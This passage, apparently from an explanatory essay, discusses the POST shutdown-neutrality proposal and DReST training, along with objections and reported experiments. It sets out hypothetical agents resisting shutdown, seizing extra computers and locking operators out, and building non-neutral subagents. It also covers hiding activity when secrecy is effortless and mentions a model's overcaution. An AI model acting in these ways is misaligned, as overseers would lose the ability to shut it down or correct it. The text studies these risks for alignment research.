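DReST needs many runs through each environment, which could make training slow. The grid agents trained with DReST became more useful in new grids than the ordinary agents within a tenth of their training. But in the first set of experiments, the language model took much longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

### High stakes

With a fixed shutdown reward, an agent's reason to interfere grows with the value of its task. A neutral agent gains nothing from a longer run as such, so in theory making that run more valuable doesn't tempt it to resist shutdown. In theory, a large shutdown reward doesn't tempt it to engineer the shutdown request either.

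The agent can still interfere for other reasons. Suppose that seizing extra computers would raise the value of a long run from 10 to 50, leave the value of a short run unchanged, and lock the operators out of the controls. The sum rises by 40, so a neutral agent seizes the computers. Its operators can then no longer shut it down, even though the agent didn't act in order to stay on. If the seizure instead alarmed them into pressing the button, the agent would still go ahead, because it ignores any change in the chance of an early shutdown and so has no reason to provoke or avoid a shutdown request.

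A reader of the LessWrong version asked about a similar case, in which the agent builds subagents that aren't neutral. According to the reply, POST alone doesn't rule this out, since the agent would build them if doing so looked good enough at every trajectory length. The reply gives two reasons for optimism. First, the easiest way for an agent to make another is to copy itself, and exact copies would also be neutral. Second, a neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown, so it won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, and people would probably notice and step in.

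The second reason is weaker if hiding takes no effort. A neutral agent won't spend effort on secrecy, but it doesn't object to secrecy that requires none, and Qwen was close to indifferent in the check where influencing shutdown made no difference to its score. A very capable agent may find many things nearly effortless. The same problem narrowed the safe range for a fixed reward, although here the agent has no motive to interfere.

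Thornley intends POST as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals. This helps only if POST is easier to instil than good goals. He expects it to be, because trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted and the rule is simple enough to carry over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet compared POST with other rules in this respect.

Theory gives grounds for worry about new situations in general. Thorstad describes a model by Krakovna and Kramar in which an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training just as well. If the agent is patient enough, the new function favours staying on. When there are many such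 states, few of the functions that fit the training favour shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are all equally likely. He says that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. The DReST results on unfamiliar grids and tasks give his view some support, but Llama's overcaution shows that a model may learn a similar rule instead of the intended one.

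### The work a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it makes agents worse at their jobs. He compares a neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes on the grounds that he will either go to jail or not, and in both cases will be better off if he keeps his money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible trajectory length but ignores how its actions affect the length.

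Suppose an agent is certain to collect 1 coin if it chooses a short run and 100 if it chooses a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run. An agent that satisfies POST chooses each run half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, yet both agents get the maximum usefulness score of 1. Thorstad points out that this loss of coins has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues agree that expected coins would be closer to what people mean by "useful", but an agent trained to maximize expected coins would prefer longer runs, the preference they want to remove.

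Thornley answers that a neutral agent would be useful in the ordinary sense when acting under uncertainty. It chooses at random when it can set the length of its run. When every option leaves the same lengths possible, it picks the one with the highest sum and behaves much like any other agent. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

An agent that is neutral about how long it runs can also neglect useful maintenance. Suppose a delivery robot could spend an hour on repairs that would make it far more likely to last the year. The repairs would slightly lower its output however long it ran, so a neutral robot skips them. Its objective doesn't distinguish repairing a worn motor from guarding the off switch, because both use effort to make an early stop less likely. The owner would have to foresee which repairs the robot will need and order them as part of its task.

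The experiments have also mainly tested whether models resist shutdown. In the 500 prompts, influencing shutdown always meant making an early shutdown less likely. A test for engineered shutdown requests would reverse the offer, giving the model a higher expected score overall for bringing its shutdown forward, but a slightly lower expected score at every given length. A neutral model should refuse that offer too.
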